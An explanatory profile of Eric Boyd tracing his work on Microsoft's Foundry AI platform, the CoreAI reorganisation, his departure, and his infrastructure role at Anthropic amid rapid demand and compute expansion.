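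Boyd's hint came true, though he may have been thinking of other companies' models, since Claude did not arrive until two years later. OpenAI remained prominent on the platform. Microsoft listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model first in its Foundry news for December 2025 and January 2026.

### Building an agent in Foundry

Microsoft presented Foundry as a way to turn AI experiments into working products. It cited a Deloitte survey in which nearly 70 percent of organisations had moved no more than 30 percent of their generative AI experiments into regular use. Developers can use Foundry through its website or from their own code with a software development kit.

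Suppose a hotel chain wants an agent that answers guests' questions and changes their bookings. Its developers first choose a model. They could send a few hundred real guest questions to one of OpenAI's models and to Claude, and compare the answers, speed and cost. If most guests ask simple questions, such as when breakfast ends, the more expensive model may not be worth the money.

The model lacks the chain's cancellation rules, so the developers next connect it to the company's data. They use Foundry IQ, which CRN describes as a toolset for bringing data into agents' work. The basic technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. When a guest asks about a refund, the software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Boyd's organisation had sold a simpler version of the search step since 2018 as Cognitive Search. At that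 time an employee had to read the results, but an agent can now act on them.

The developers then build the agent with Foundry Agent Service. They write its instructions and decide which other programs it may use, in this case the booking system. If a guest asks to arrive a day later, the agent looks up the booking, checks for a free room, makes the change and reports back. At each step, the model has to choose the next action based on the results so far. In 2023, Boyd told VentureBeat that models were already "really pretty good" at setting out the steps to solve an open-ended problem, but that making them great at it still required research.

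Once guests are using the agent, the developers have to monitor it. Microsoft says Foundry lets them trace prompts, models and what happens while the software runs. If the agent charges a guest a fee she doesn't owe, a trace could show that it had retrieved last year's cancellation policy. The developers would then need to remove the old document, and a better model would probably not help.

Boyd said the companies that did best started with a clear problem in one of four areas: creating content, summarising it, writing code, or searching data by meaning. When customers arrived with "grandiose ideas" of what AI could do, his team occasionally had to "walk them back".

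Microsoft has also brought much of Boyd's earlier work under the Foundry name. The product menu beside his Microsoft biography lists both Azure OpenAI and Azure Speech under Foundry, though Azure Machine Learning still has its own entry. A shared platform makes it easier to choose among models, but a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model must still retest them on another.

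### The CoreAI reorganisation

Two months after Foundry's launch, Boyd's team moved to a new division. On 13 January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, told employees in *Introducing CoreAI* (2025) that AI would change every layer of software and that companies would increasingly build applications from agents. He wanted the people who made Microsoft's programming tools to work more closely with those who ran its AI models.

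The new division, CoreAI – Platform and Tools, combined the AI Platform, the Developer Division (which makes programming tools such as Visual Studio) and three teams from the office of the chief technology officer. Those teams were AI Supercomputer; AI Agentic Runtimes, which worked on the software that agents run on; and Engineering Thrive, which worked on developer productivity.

Jay Parikh led CoreAI and reported to Nadella. He had run engineering at Meta and had been at Microsoft for only two months. Four leaders and their teams reported to him, with the titles that Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces New CoreAI* (2025) lists:

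| Leader | Post in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eric Boyd | Corporate vice president, AI Platform |
| Jason Taylor | Corporate vice president and deputy chief technology officer, AI Infrastructure |
| Julia Liuson | President, Developer Division |
| Tim Bozarth | Corporate vice president, Developer Infrastructure |

Scott Guthrie, whose division had included Boyd's team since 2018, kept Cloud + AI and with it Azure's core business, including the cloud infrastructure and databases. Nadella described Azure as the infrastructure for AI, with Foundry and the programming tools built on top of it. Boyd was therefore responsible for a platform that depended on another division's cloud. Nadella expected Parikh and Guthrie to work closely together, and added that customers and competitors do not care about Microsoft's internal boundaries. Boyd's biography was never updated and still places his team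 in Cloud + AI.

Some later descriptions of Boyd's job seem too broad in light of the reorganisation. Haranas credits him with helping to lead GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the Office programs, but Nadella gave the development of GitHub Copilot to CoreAI as a whole. Thurrott is probably more accurate in saying that Boyd's team delivered Foundry and Foundry IQ and powered Microsoft's own Copilot applications. Bloomberg put Boyd's staff at about 1,500, which was enough for that work without the Copilot product teams.

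Boyd probably shared the hardware work with Taylor and Guthrie, since Taylor had AI infrastructure in his title and Guthrie ran the cloud. Boyd certainly managed pools of GPUs for other teams, though according to Redmondmag's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* (2026), he oversaw both the hardware and the software engineering that supported OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure.

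### Leaving Microsoft

Boyd announced his departure about a week before he started at Anthropic, after nearly 17 years at Microsoft. In his farewell post, which GeekWire quoted, he said Microsoft was the only employer his children had ever known him to have. He called his years of bringing large language models to customers the most exciting part of his career. He did not name his next employer, but promised "more to come next week".

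Other leaders close to Boyd's work also left their roles. Asha Sharma, who had led product work on the AI Platform, became head of Microsoft's gaming business on 20 February 2026, as Nadella announced in *Asha Sharma named EVP and CEO, Microsoft Gaming* (2026). The platform lost its heads of product and engineering within about six weeks. Liuson announced her retirement the same year, after more than 34 years at the company. GeekWire described her retirement as part of a wider wave of executive departures, at a time when Nadella wanted fewer layers of management. Boyd has not linked his own departure to the reorganisation, and there is no good evidence that it forced him out.

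Microsoft does not appear to have named a successor to Boyd. The closest candidate is Tina Schuchman, a corporate vice president in CoreAI who leads product and engineering for Foundry's agent platform, according to her Microsoft biography. In a post on Microsoft's official blog on 28 October 2026, she and GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, introduced software for agents that use several companies' models.

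Schuchman's job covers an important part of what Boyd ran, but her biography does not mention Azure Machine Learning or the internal GPU systems. Her title does not show that she took over his whole role either, because Yina Arenas was already signing Microsoft blog posts as corporate vice president for Microsoft Foundry on 16 March, before Boyd left. Microsoft may well have divided his responsibilities among several people.

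### The job at Anthropic

Boyd started at Anthropic on 7 April 2026. In a post that day, quoted by GeekWire, he said he had joined mainly because the company had "the absolute leading models" and a culture "committed to their mission". He wrote that the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over the previous two months had particularly impressed him, and that he wanted to help bring powerful AI to the world "in a way that brings the benefits to everyone".

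The last reason echoes a concern he had raised with MIT Sloan Management Review more than three years earlier, which makes it a little more than politeness towards a new employer. But people rarely criticise a company on their first day there, and he did not explain in the post why he wanted to leave Microsoft. He also did not say what he thought Anthropic's mission required of his team.

Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, said Boyd would build and scale the infrastructure that the company needed for research and products, and that his experience with large business systems would help it "meet record demand from customers around the world".

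Research and products use the same kinds of chips in different ways. Researchers training a new model may need thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the run. Customers need quick replies throughout the day, and their demand rises and falls. A company dividing its chips between the two has to weigh longer waits for customers against delays to its next model. Boyd had dealt with a version of this problem in Microsoft's shared pool of GPUs.

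Boyd also knew Anthropic as a supplier of models to Foundry. Redmondmag reports that he spent several years leading the engineering of the systems that hosted Anthropic's models on Azure, but this is an exaggeration, because Claude had been on Foundry for less than five months when he left. He had worked with OpenAI's models for much longer.

### Demand, chips and reliability

Anthropic was growing rapidly when it hired Boyd. The day before he started, Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so the company was taking in about $2.5 billion a month, up from $750 million a little over three months earlier. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

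Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing needs because prices differ between models. But every reply requires chips, and sales could hardly have more than tripled without a large increase in use.

Anthropic had already arranged for more computing power. Anthropic (2025) had announced in November that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with the company Fluidstack, starting with sites in Texas and New York that were to open during 2026. The April announcement added a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips need, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

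Most of that capacity was not yet available in April. The new TPUs would start to arrive in 2027, and some data centres were still under construction. In the meantime, Anthropic had to get more work out of the chips it already had. Much of the work Boyd's engineers had done with speech models at Microsoft had the same aim.

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it can match each job to a suitable chip and depend less on any one supplier. This takes extra engineering, because software tuned for one chip may run badly on another. In 2017 Boyd had announced ONNX, a shared file format meant to reduce a similar problem, but such a format solves only a small part of it at Anthropic's scale.

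Reliability was the more visible difficulty. The Decoder's *Anthropic hires Microsoft's Azure AI chief to fix its infrastructure problems* reported that Anthropic had been struggling to keep its services running smoothly as demand for Claude Code and other products surged, but gave no figures for outages. The headline makes repairs sound like Boyd's main task, though Patil's statement mentioned demand but not failures.

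Some of the trouble dated back to August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse, according to an account by Anthropic that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted that September. The company said it never lowered quality because of demand or server load. Users can find such faults harder to recognise than an outage, because Claude still answers.

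Anthropic also hired others to deal with these problems. Todd Underwood, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, had already joined as head of reliability to build a new engineering team, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google and OpenAI SRE Todd Underwood joins Anthropic*. Tim Hughes had run energy, leasing and land since February 2026. In May, Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, joined to work on computing capacity. In August, a chip specialist from Google joined the compute team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). It is not clear how Boyd's responsibilities fit with theirs.

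Anthropic kept looking for data-centre capacity after Boyd arrived. By June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres totalling over one gigawatt, according to Boston Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which cited The Information. On 10 August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its asset management business and the Singaporean investor GIC would own a new platform, Theseus Infrastructure, to build data centres and lease them to Anthropic long-term.

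Anthropic announced the Fluidstack and TPU agreements before Boyd started, and Hughes's job title covers leasing, so it would be a mistake to credit Boyd with these deals. No public evidence connects him with any particular outage, or with an improvement in reliability since April.

As of early December 2026, Boyd's last known public statement at Anthropic is a LinkedIn post from June, which Haranas quoted in July. Boyd wrote that he had been telling people "I'm working in the future" because he had been able to use the company's Fable 5 model for two months, and he called it "a step change forward". The post was about the model, not his team's work. There is no published account of what he has achieved in the job.
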